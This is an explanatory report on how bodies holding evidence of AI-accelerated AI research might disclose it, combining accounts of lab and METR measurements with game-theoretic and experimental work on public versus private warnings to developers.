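# Public announcements and confidential briefings as ways to disclose evidence of AI acceleration

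## Evidence of AI acceleration and the channels for disclosing it

AI acceleration means that AI progress gets faster because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and development. A body that finds evidence of it can publish the evidence, brief a few governments or AI developers in confidence, or brief them first and publish later. The choice can affect whether developers slow down, as well as how secret the evidence stays. A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did too needs to know what they have heard, and after a confidential warning it may not know.

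AI development accelerates through a loop in which a laboratory hands some of its coding and experiments to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the new model then takes on more of the work, and that each round leaves people less time to check the newest system before it helps build its successor. If each model cut the wait for the next by a quarter, a gap of twelve months would shrink to nine, then to just under seven, then to about five. The cut may not repeat, because computing power or the tasks that only people can do may come to limit the pace. Acceleration can be well under way long before the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

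### Three measures from two laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its own research and development the models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that under 1% of the work was at AL4 in February 2026 and 26% in August, with no area of work at AL5. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index with Claude agents. One agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research activities, another looked into how people and models had carried them out, and a third rated the AI contribution. Vlădescu's article,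 dated 31 October, still gives the August value as the current one.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and its definition specifies how long the tasks should be but not how often the system must succeed. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

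In its system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic also assesses whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic did not count this threshold as met in September 2026, when its card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from that November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers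 a single model while the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research.

The same company produced and published all three measures. The closest thing to an outside check came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR had spent about eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR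 described this estimate as uncertain.

### Why the evidence is ambiguous

Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when AI does a growing share of the work. OpenAI concedes that its overall pace probably won't increase as much as its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and computing power limits the rest. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

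Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, while benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because if six elevenths of the work ran twelve times faster and the rest ran at its old speed, the whole would take half as long. But the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and it gave tentative reasons to doubt even those numbers. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample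 size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic's index has Claude rate Claude's work instead of asking staff how productive they feel. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method. Until other laboratories count in the same way, nobody can tell whether 26% is high for the industry. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI published a different measure, the improvement over time in its models' perplexity, and proposed that others do the same. Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

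The evidence of acceleration also depends on which models one counts. Thezvi grants that, on public models alone, a sceptic can argue that the rate of progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise stayed the same. The steeper line appears only when the chart includes unreleased models, which people outside the company cannot add. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues more generally that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

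Even if the growth rate were settled, people could still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. By METR's two central figures, the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase. AI alone would then raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is short of double, whereas counting the whole increase makes it nearly double. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. In it, METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, and agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

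*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Neither version was false, but a government that planned to act at a factor of two would have read them very differently.

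Waiting for unmistakable evidence may not help. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the data depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Who holds the evidence

A monitor is any body that holds evidence of acceleration and decides whom to tell. The laboratories monitor themselves and hold the most evidence, including unreleased models, training records and the daily habits of their researchers. METR sees what a laboratory chooses to show it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),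 Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

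Governments also have their own monitors. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI is a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the administration halted its public model assessments in June 2026. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Both bodies know a good deal about what particular models can do, but this is limited evidence of acceleration because testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its makers worked or how much of the work AI did. International expert panels, such as the scientists who write the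 International AI Safety Report, have even less direct access to the data and rely mostly on what others publish or share with them.

### Senders, recipients and what a warning can do

Economists who work on information design study how one party can influence others solely through the information it gives them. Bergemann and Morris (2019) survey the field in *Information Design*. The sender provides the information, and a recipient hears it and then chooses what to do. For example, METR is the sender when it reports on Anthropic, and Google is a recipient if it uses the report to decide whether to delay a training run. The sender cannot force anyone to act, nor can it change the consequences of what they do.

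Commitment means that the sender fixes its reporting rule before it sees the evidence and then follows it. For example, a monitor might announce in January that it will issue a warning whenever its estimate of acceleration passes a factor of two, then issue one in November despite a laboratory's objections. Without commitment, the sender chooses its message after learning the facts, when it may have reasons to shade them. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that assuming commitment may be problematic in many settings, but they keep it as a benchmark. They also stress that the sender need not know the truth when it sets the rule. A doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what is wrong with the patient, and a monitor can choose a measure of acceleration before anyone knows whether acceleration is real.

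How recipients' choices affect one another matters as much as what they believe. Actions, such as slowing down, are strategic complements when each becomes more attractive to one party if others take it too. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added six weeks of safety work to the development of each new model. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so the delay puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its rivals delay too. Anthropic went ahead alone, so complementarity does not rule out one party acting first. Actions are strategic substitutes when each becomes less attractive if others take it. If the British institute pays for an expensive test of a model and shares the results, CAISSI gains less from running the same test.

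Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing a fact. Everyone must also know that the others know it, know that the others know that they know it, and so on without end. Suppose OpenAI and Google have each learned in confidence that AI is speeding up research across the industry, and each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. Neither knows that the other has learned this, so neither can count on the other to pause.

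What a warning does to a recipient's beliefs depends on how often the sender would have sent it anyway. Let a government think acceleration as likely as not, so that its prior, the probability it holds before any message, is 50%. The monitor always warns when acceleration is real and warns half the time when it is not; that half is its false-alarm rate. In 100 such situations acceleration is real in 50, and the monitor warns in all of them. In the other 50 it warns in 25. It therefore warns 75 times and is right in 50 of them, so the government's posterior, its probability after hearing the warning, is two thirds. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

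P(real | warning) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

This monitor always gives a warning when acceleration is real, so a government that hears nothing can lower its probability of acceleration to zero. After a warning, a recipient's probability still depends on where it started. A sceptical government that starts at 20% rises to only one third.

Whether two thirds is enough depends on what the recipient stands to lose. A government willing to act at 60% will follow the monitor's recommendation, but one that needs 75% will ignore it. The obedience constraint is the condition that following the recommendation is the recipient's best choice. With a prior of 50% and a false-alarm rate of *f*, the posterior is 1/(1 + *f*), so the monitor can persuade the more demanding government only if *f* is at most one third. This assumes that the recipient knows the rule and trusts the monitor to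 keep to it. A laboratory about to sell shares might boast of rapid progress whether or not it had made any, and one that feared regulation might play progress down in either case. Neither message would change the recipient's prior, because it would have been sent regardless.

### Four channels

Publication sends everyone the same message, and each recipient knows that the others have received it. Once METR's report had reached the news agencies, OpenAI could assume that Google had heard the finding and that Google assumed the same of OpenAI. But only the finding came close to common knowledge, because most of the best evidence stayed with METR and Anthropic. Readers had to judge the finding by how much they trusted METR.

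In separate private briefings, the monitor speaks to each recipient alone and tells the public nothing. A recipient can learn only from the monitor whether the others were briefed and whether they were told the same thing, and it has to take the monitor's word for it. Three laboratories could all learn that acceleration is under way while each believes it was the only one told.

A joint closed briefing gives several recipients the same message together and withholds it from everyone else. Because the recipients see one another hear the message, its content becomes common knowledge among them. Separate briefings don't have this effect, much as an email sent to each person individually doesn't show who else received it. People outside the room may not know that the meeting took place.

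When the monitor briefs first and publishes later, a few recipients learn the findings before everyone else, usually under an embargo, a fixed period in which they agree to say nothing. Whether they know about each other depends on whether the monitor briefed them together or one by one. After publication everyone knows the findings, and can also learn that some recipients had them earlier if the monitor discloses the briefings. This happened to a small degree with METR's assessment, because Anthropic had to read the text in order to redact it and so saw the findings before its rivals did.

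## Comparing one public message with separate private messages

A monitor that wants two developers to slow down can publish one warning or write to each of them separately. Which works better depends on whether a developer is better or worse off when its rival also slows down, and on why the monitor wants the slowdown. Bergemann and Morris analyze this choice in a small game where a government tries to get two firms to invest. If "invest" is relabeled "slow down", the same game describes the two developers. The payoffs below are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not measured at any AI laboratory.

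### Two developers and a monitor

Acceleration is real with probability 1/2, and each of the two developers must decide whether to slow down without knowing if it is real. A developer that carries on as before gets a payoff of 0. One that slows down gets *x* if acceleration is real, where *x* is between 0 and 1, and −1 if it is not. If both slow down, each gets an extra ε, which can be positive or negative.

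| Payoff from slowing down | The other slows down | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is real | x + ε | x |
| Acceleration is not real | −1 + ε | −1 |

With *x* = 0.3, the loss from an unnecessary slowdown is more than three times the gain from a justified one. A developer that has heard nothing therefore carries on, because if it slowed down alone it would lose 0.35 on average.

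When ε is positive, slowing down is a strategic complement, because a developer loses less ground to a rival that slows down too. When ε is negative, slowing down is a strategic substitute. Once one developer pauses, the other may gain more by continuing and taking the market, so it would give up more by pausing too. Both effects can operate at once, and ε is their sum.

The monitor commits to warning both developers when acceleration is real. When it is not, the monitor commits to warning each developer with probability *p*, and both at once with probability *r*. With a public warning, *r* equals *p*, because either both developers get the false alarm or neither does. With private messages, the monitor can choose how often the false alarms coincide, and if *p* is at most one half, it can set *r* to zero.

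### How many false alarms developers tolerate

A developer that receives a warning has to weigh the true alarms against the false ones. In a true alarm the other developer gets the warning too, so slowing down pays *x* + ε. In a false alarm it costs 1, and the developer gets the extra ε only if its rival has had the same false alarm. Since the two states are equally likely, slowing down is worthwhile when *x* + ε − *p* + ε*r* is at least zero, which is to say when

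p ≤ x + ε + εr

This is the obedience constraint for the game. In Bergemann and Morris's version, the government issues false alarms on purpose because it wants firms to invest even in bad times, and *p* is how often it can do so before firms stop following its messages. A monitor may not want to issue false alarms, but if its measurements are sometimes wrong, *p* is the highest false-alarm rate at which developers still follow its warnings.

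The channel enters through the last term, ε*r*. When ε is positive, that term loosens the constraint, so the monitor does best by making the false alarms coincide completely. That means a public message, and putting *r* = *p* into the constraint gives a highest tolerable rate of

p = (x + ε) / (1 − ε)

When ε is negative, coinciding false alarms tighten the constraint. The monitor then does best with private messages whose false alarms never coincide, and putting *r* = 0 gives

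p = x + ε

This formula holds only up to one half, because two developers cannot each get a false alarm more than half the time without sometimes getting one at the same time. (Bergemann and Morris give the condition as *x* > 1/2, which looks like an error because it can make a probability in their table negative.) Above one half, the private limit becomes *x*/(1 − 2ε).

When *x* = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, developers will follow public warnings with a false-alarm rate of up to 44.4%, but private ones only up to 40%. Each developer gains 0.4 from acting on a true alarm. If both act on a false alarm, each loses 0.9, so they break even when 0.9*p* = 0.4, where *p* is the false-alarm rate. A developer that acts on a false alarm alone loses 1, so it breaks even when *p* = 0.4. When ε = −0.1, the private limit is higher than the public one. The gain from a true alarm falls to 0.2 and the loss from a shared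 mistake rises to 1.1, so the public limit is 18.2% and the private limit is 20%.

If the monitor draws false alarms independently for the two developers, both receive one with probability *p*². The limits then lie in between, at 41.7% for ε = 0.1 and 19.6% for ε = −0.1.

These gaps are small because ε is small. At ε = 0.3, the public limit is 85.7% and the private limit is 75%. At ε = 0.35, the public limit reaches 100%, so each developer would slow down without any evidence if it were sure the other would too. These limits assume that the developers follow the warnings whenever both would gain by doing so. When ε is positive, there can be another equilibrium in which each ignores the warning because it expects the other to, and a monitor that plans for this outcome (worst-case selection) can allow fewer false alarms.

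A message counts as public in this game if the developers know that they always get the same one, even if nobody else sees it. If the monitor sent identical letters under a rule that both developers knew and trusted, each could work out the other's letter from its own, and the result would be the same as with publication. A joint closed briefing would also have this effect. If the monitor instead briefs the developers separately without such a rule, one may underestimate how often its rival hears the same thing. If ε is positive, it may then ignore a warning that it would have followed had the monitor published it.

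The limits are lower if the monitor also misses some real accelerations. If it catches only 80% of them, every limit falls by a fifth, so the public limit at ε = 0.1 drops from 44.4% to 35.6%.

The monitor also has less influence over developers that have their own evidence, which is one of Bergemann and Morris's general findings. Setting ε to zero removes the rival's effect, and a developer with no data will then follow a warning only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 30%. Suppose instead that the developer has measurements that are right 70% of the time. The limit falls to 12.9% if they indicate no acceleration and rises to 70% if they indicate acceleration. Laboratories often have better data than an outside monitor, so the monitor may need a much lower false-alarm rate than the simple formulas give.

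### What the monitor wants

So far the monitor has valued each developer's slowdown equally, whatever the other developer did. It wanted its messages to coincide only because that made its warnings easier to follow, which Bergemann and Morris call an instrumental reason. It may also have an intrinsic reason, meaning that it cares directly about which developers act together.

Suppose the monitor wants at least one leading developer to be working slowly and carefully at any time, as insurance, and doesn't mind which. A public false alarm is then wasteful because it slows both developers when one would be enough. With private messages, the monitor can warn one developer in 40% of the cases without acceleration and the other in a different 40%, so one of them slows down in 80% of these cases. The public message achieves this in only 44.4%. Private messages work better here even though ε is positive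 and each developer tolerates fewer false alarms from them.

| Outcome when acceleration is not real (x = 0.3) | ε = 0.1, public | ε = 0.1, private | ε = −0.1, public | ε = −0.1, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given developer slows down | 44.4% | 40% | 18.2% | 20% |
| At least one slows down | 44.4% | 80% | 18.2% | 40% |
| Both slow down | 44.4% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |

Bergemann and Morris show that if *x* is above one half and ε is close to zero, the monitor can ensure that at least one developer always slows down. It tosses a coin to decide which developer gets the false alarm. A developer that gets a warning then puts the probability that acceleration is real at two thirds, which is enough for it to slow down. If the monitor needs both developers to slow down, private messages with separate false alarms do not help.

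The monitor warns both developers when acceleration is real, whether it uses public or private messages, so private messages have an advantage only when acceleration is not real. The 80% is therefore useful only to a monitor that wants some slowing down even then.

A monitor that wants only accurate decisions does not need deliberate false alarms. If its evidence is perfect, it sets *p* to zero, developers gain from following every warning, and the choice of channel makes no difference in this game. If its evidence is imperfect, the limits are the highest error rates at which developers will still follow its warnings. A single wrong measurement misleads both developers, so *r* equals *p* unless the monitor has a separate measurement for each. When slowing down is a complement, this shared error is not a disadvantage, and the monitor should make sure both developers know that they heard the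 same thing. When slowing down is a substitute, the shared error, rather than publication, lowers the tolerable rate from 20% to 18.2%.

A monitor that wants the best for the developers may not want them to be accurate. Bergemann and Morris show this by adding a spillover, an amount *z* that each party gains whenever the other acts, whether or not it acts itself. For example, if a laboratory's pause makes everyone safer, its rival benefits even if it does nothing. The spillover doesn't change what either developer chooses, because neither controls the other, but it does change what is good for them jointly. In a shared false alarm each developer now gets −1 + ε + *z*, which is positive once *z* exceeds 0.9 in the example with ε = 0.1. Above that value, a monitor that cares only about the two developers' welfare would want them to slow down even on a false alarm, and the choice between public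 and private messages matters to it again. With a single recipient whose interests it shared, the monitor would always do best to tell the whole truth.

### More than two recipients

Most of the general theory sets ε to zero, so recipients don't affect one another and only the sender cares who acts together. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a sender who tries to get a group of people to adopt a product, and distinguishes senders by how they value additional adopters. The sender's payoff is supermodular if each further adopter adds more value when more people have already adopted, as when a pause does little good until the last developer joins. It is submodular if each further adopter adds less, as when any one laboratory could do the safety work that all of them need.

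Arieli and Babichenko proved that, for supermodular payoffs, the sender should make its positive recommendations coincide as much as possible, and they extended this result to recipients who affect one another. They also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a public message to be optimal. Bergemann and Morris wrote more simply in their survey that public messages are best for supermodular payoffs, while private messages, which coincide as little as possible, are best for submodular ones.

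If the recipients differ, making their recommendations coincide as much as possible is not the same as publishing them. Suppose that ε is zero, that developer A has *x* = 0.3 and that developer B, with more to lose, has *x* = 0.2. With private messages, the monitor can send B a false alarm in 20% of the cases without acceleration, and send A one in those same cases and in a further 10%. Both will follow the warnings. If the monitor publishes every message, A can see when it alone has been warned. This happens only in false alarms, so A ignores those warnings. A single public warning that both will follow can have a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, which is the limit for B, the more demanding recipient.

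Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, show how large the gap between private and public messages can become. Their example has *n* identical recipients and a state that is real with probability 1/(*n* + 1). A recipient who acts gains 1 if the state is real and loses 1 if it is not, and the sender succeeds if at least one recipient acts. If the sender is a monitor and the recipients are nine developers, acceleration is real one time in ten. Under the best private scheme, the monitor warns all nine when acceleration is real, and otherwise warns only one, chosen at random. A developer that gets a warning then faces even odds and is willing to act, so the monitor always succeeds. With public messages, all nine developers reach the same conclusion, and the monitor can get them to act at most 20% of the time. For *n* recipients the limit is 2/(*n* + 1), which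 falls as the group grows.

This example favours private messages as strongly as possible, because the monitor needs only one responder and nine out of ten alarms are false. If it needed all nine responders, it would gain nothing by spreading its false alarms among them.

The channels also differ in how hard it is to find the best rule. Dughmi and Xu assume that more action is never worse for the sender. They show that, with private messages, a computer can find the best rule efficiently if the sender cares only about how many recipients act, or if its payoff is supermodular. For submodular payoffs, an efficient method guarantees about 63% of the best possible result, less a small error. With public messages, even the simplest aim, getting as many recipients as possible to act, is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee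 even a tenth of the best possible result in every case.

The difficulty arises because one public message has to suit every recipient at once. In Dughmi and Xu's proof, recipients correspond to points in a network, and no two recipients who act on the same message can be linked. Finding large groups of unlinked points is a well-known hard problem.

A monitor of AI acceleration can probably ignore this result, because the proof needs many possible states of the world. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, proved that if the number of states is fixed, a computer can find the best public rule efficiently, whatever the sender's aim. With only two states, acceleration real or not, a recipient's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each recipient acts above some cutoff. Six developers have at most six cutoffs, which divide the possible beliefs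 into at most seven ranges. The same developers act throughout a range, so the monitor only has to choose among the ranges. However, Xu notes that the best private rule can be hard to approximate closely even with two states.

The computation is trivial for a handful of developers, but the cutoffs are hard to determine because a monitor rarely knows how much evidence a laboratory or government would need before acting.

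Xu also gives practical reasons why senders choose public messages even though private ones can usually achieve more. There may be too many recipients to approach individually, the recipients may share what they hear, and telling them different things may be unfair. Sharing would undo the private schemes above, because developers who compared messages would learn that a warning sent to only one of them was a false alarm.

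### What people did in the laboratory

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) tested Bergemann and Morris's game with paid participants. In the first of two experiments, 432 people from subject pools in Amsterdam and Munich played it online in pairs. Each person acted as a worker deciding whether to work on a project that was equally likely to be easy or difficult, and a computerised manager recommended what to do. Some pairs played a version with complements and others a version with substitutes. Payoffs were in points worth five cents each.

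| Own payoff | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy project, both work | 210 | 210 |
| Easy project, work alone | 180 | 260 |
| Difficult project, both work | 100 | 20 |
| Difficult project, work alone | 70 | 70 |
| Do not work | 170 | 170 |

Subtracting the 170 points for not working and dividing by 100 converts the points to the notation above. The game with complements has *x* = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and the game with substitutes has *x* = 0.9 and ε = −0.5. These interactions are much stronger than in the two-developer example.

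The manager recommended working whenever a project was easy, and also on some difficult projects, which were the false alarms. Participants saw this rule, including the false-alarm rate, before they played. Ziegler assigned each person to public or private messages, and everyone played 20 rounds at each of three false-alarm rates. The last row below gives the limits from the formulas.

| False-alarm rate for each worker | Complements, public | Complements, private | Substitutes, public | Substitutes, private |
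|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| Just inside the limit | 48% | 34% | 23% | 34% |
| Too high | 71% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Limit for a risk-neutral worker | 57% | 40% | 27% | 40% |

Within each row, Ziegler chose the rates so that following the recommendations would be about equally profitable under either channel. If people behaved as the theory assumes, just inside the limit they would work 74% of the time with public messages and 67% with private ones under complements. Under substitutes, they would work 62% of the time with public messages and 67% with private ones.

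The obedience constraint predicted behaviour fairly well. Participants followed 78% to 90% of recommendations when the false-alarm rate was inside the limit, and 66% when it was too high. Near the limit, they were more cautious than the theory assumes and followed recommendations 13 percentage points less often than at the low rate. Many were risk-averse. When the rate was too high, however, they trusted the manager more than they should have.

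In the complements game, the share of people who worked was 9 percentage points higher with public messages than with private ones, while the theory predicted a difference of 3 points. In the substitutes game, the theory predicted that the share would be about 4 points higher with private messages, but there was no detectable difference. Private messages more often recommended working in that game, but people were less willing to follow them, and the two effects cancelled out. Within the limits, participants followed public recommendations more often than private ones, by about 5 points in the substitutes game and just under 4 points in the complements game. The theory predicted no difference in either game.

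Participants in the game with complements could also have settled on ignoring the manager, since they gain from working only if their partner is likely to work too. This seldom happened, and even just inside the limit, only 4% of groups worked in three or fewer of the twenty rounds. Participants still followed recommendations less often than in the game with substitutes, possibly because they worried about unreliable partners.

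Ziegler ruled out the possibility that private messages were just a riskier bet. Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with the same odds and average gains and losses as the game, but no partner. Their choices were the same whether the lottery was based on public or private messages, so the advantage of public messages appeared only when people had to think about someone else.

One of Ziegler's two explanations is that private messages make behaviour noisier. They are harder to reason about, because a participant has to consider what the partner may have heard. With public messages, people made about 1.2 fewer errors in comprehension quizzes, from a baseline of 6.7, and their behaviour varied less. If a partner is unpredictable, following a recommendation is less often the best choice. Ziegler split the groups by how erratic they were and found that, under substitutes, private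 messages beat public ones by 5 points in the steadier groups, which matches the theory. In the more erratic groups, public messages did better by about 3 points.

The other explanation is that people dislike unequal treatment. After each round, participants saw what the manager had recommended to them and their partner. Those who got a false alarm in the first round under a new private rule knew that their partner had received better advice, and they worked 12 percentage points less often in later rounds. The drop almost disappeared when the message was public and the partner had been misled too. Participants who got the good advice while their partner got the bad didn't react this way, so a general wish to hear the same thing as others doesn't explain the drop.

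Ziegler attributes roughly 61% of the unexpected advantage of public messages to their simplicity and the rest to unequal treatment. This split is tentative because the whole advantage is only about 4 percentage points and Ziegler did not plan this part of the analysis in advance. A separate measure of how much participants minded unequal payoffs did not explain why they followed public messages more, so they seem to object more to the manager's conduct than to the other person's higher pay.

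In the second experiment, 120 of 360 new participants played the manager. They earned a fixed 90 points plus 100 for every worker who chose to work, and could pick either channel and any of the three false-alarm rates. These senders used public messages in 55% of periods, and about 22 percentage points more often under complements than under substitutes. They understood much of the theory and took some advantage of the general appeal of public messages, though less than they could have.

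Senders were worse at choosing how often to mislead. The typical sender chose the rate just inside the limit, but many exceeded it and would have persuaded more people by misleading less often. When asked, senders underestimated how strongly workers reacted to a higher false-alarm rate. Over time they learned to choose the low rate more often. A monitor with a stake in getting developers to slow down could make the same mistake and warn so often that fewer of them act.

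### From paid participants to states and laboratories

Ziegler's participants knew the odds, the payoffs and the manager's rule exactly. A government knows none of these for AI acceleration, and may not know whether slowing down would make its rivals more inclined to slow down (a complement) or less (a substitute). Ziegler points out that the experiments covered only pairs of recipients, although many real audiences are large. He also suggests testing what happens when people have to learn the sender's rule from experience. The experiments covered only senders who wanted as much action as possible, not monitors that wanted recipients to decide correctly.

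Commitment may matter most here. The manager could not depart from the rule after seeing the project, whereas a laboratory reporting on itself often can. Ziegler reviews earlier experiments in which senders could say anything and were more truthful when they spoke publicly to several recipients. That supports publishing, but the recipients in those experiments wanted different things and did not depend on each other's choices.

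The two explanations probably don't apply equally well to governments and large laboratories. These organisations employ analysts who can reason about what a rival may have heard, so they should be less confused than participants who had an hour or two to learn a game. But an organisation can be unpredictable for other reasons, such as a change of minister or a dispute between its safety and sales teams, and when actions are complements, that unpredictability would also make rivals less willing to act on a private warning.

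Resentment could be stronger among states than among the experiment's participants, who were strangers, earned about 26 euros and changed partners every round. A government that held back its industry because of a false alarm, and then learned that the monitor had told its rival to carry on, might suspect that the monitor had treated them differently on purpose. The participants always learned what their partners had heard, but secret briefings could hide unequal treatment from a government for a long time, perhaps forever. If governments did find out, they would trust the monitor's later warnings less, including the true ones.

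## Making sure recipients can act together

Two developers can both believe a warning and still race, because neither knows what the other will do. This problem mostly doesn't arise in the investment game, where developers by assumption follow warnings whenever both would gain. In a simpler game that isolates the problem, acceleration is real and each developer the monitor briefs believes it.

### When slowing down is worth the risk

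If both developers slow down, each gains 3. A developer that slows down alone loses 2, and one that races gets 0 whatever its rival does. These payoffs are illustrative too. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down pays on average

3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2

This is positive only when *q* is above 40%, so below that a developer does better to race.

Suppose a monitor briefs Google in confidence and doesn't mention OpenAI. Google thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI has had the same briefing, and expects OpenAI to race if it hasn't. Then *q* is at most 30%, slowing down would leave Google worse off by at least 0.5 on average, and Google races. If OpenAI has had the briefing and reasons the same way, both race and each misses a gain of 3. Even a 50% chance that OpenAI has been briefed might not be enough, because a rival that knows about the acceleration may still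 race. If Google thinks there is a 75% chance that OpenAI would slow down after a briefing, *q* is only 37.5%.

Better evidence of acceleration wouldn't help here, since Google already believes the warning.

### Confirmations back and forth

Google could pass the warning on to OpenAI and ask for a confirmation. Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even a long exchange of confirmations can leave two players unable to act together. In his game, only one player learns whether a risky joint action is worth taking. The players' computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Every message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. First OpenAI knows about the warning, then Google knows that OpenAI knows, then OpenAI knows that Google knows this, and so on. But whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the layers always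 stop and the players never reach common knowledge.

The missing layer sounds like a technicality, but it can stop both players from acting, however many messages get through. Rubinstein's proof requires that acting alone costs more than acting together gains. The slowing game doesn't meet this condition when the loss is 2, so let the loss be 4, which raises the threshold from 40% to 57%. Let one message in ten go missing. Let acceleration be real with probability 0.49, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and let Google send nothing if it isn't. The argument then goes like this:

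1. OpenAI has received nothing. Either there is no acceleration (probability 0.51) or there is and the warning went missing (0.049). That makes it 91% likely that there is no acceleration, so OpenAI races.
2. Google has sent the warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning went missing (10%) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (9%). The chance that OpenAI has the warning is therefore 9 in 19, or 47%. This is below 57%, so Google races even if it is sure that OpenAI would act on the warning.
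3. OpenAI has received the warning, confirmed it and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 47% chance that Google has the confirmation. If Google doesn't have it, Google races, as step 2 showed. So OpenAI races as well.

Each further step repeats the reasoning of the third, so both developers race whether they have exchanged two messages or two hundred. More reliable email doesn't solve the problem, because the 47% rises towards 50% as failures become rarer but never reaches it. If both developers had heard the warning in the same room, slowing down together would have been an equilibrium.

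With the original loss of 2, the threshold is 40%, so a 47% chance is enough. Google can slow down once it has sent the warning if it expects OpenAI to act on the warning. Confirmations can therefore work when the loss from slowing down alone is fairly small, even though they still don't create common knowledge.

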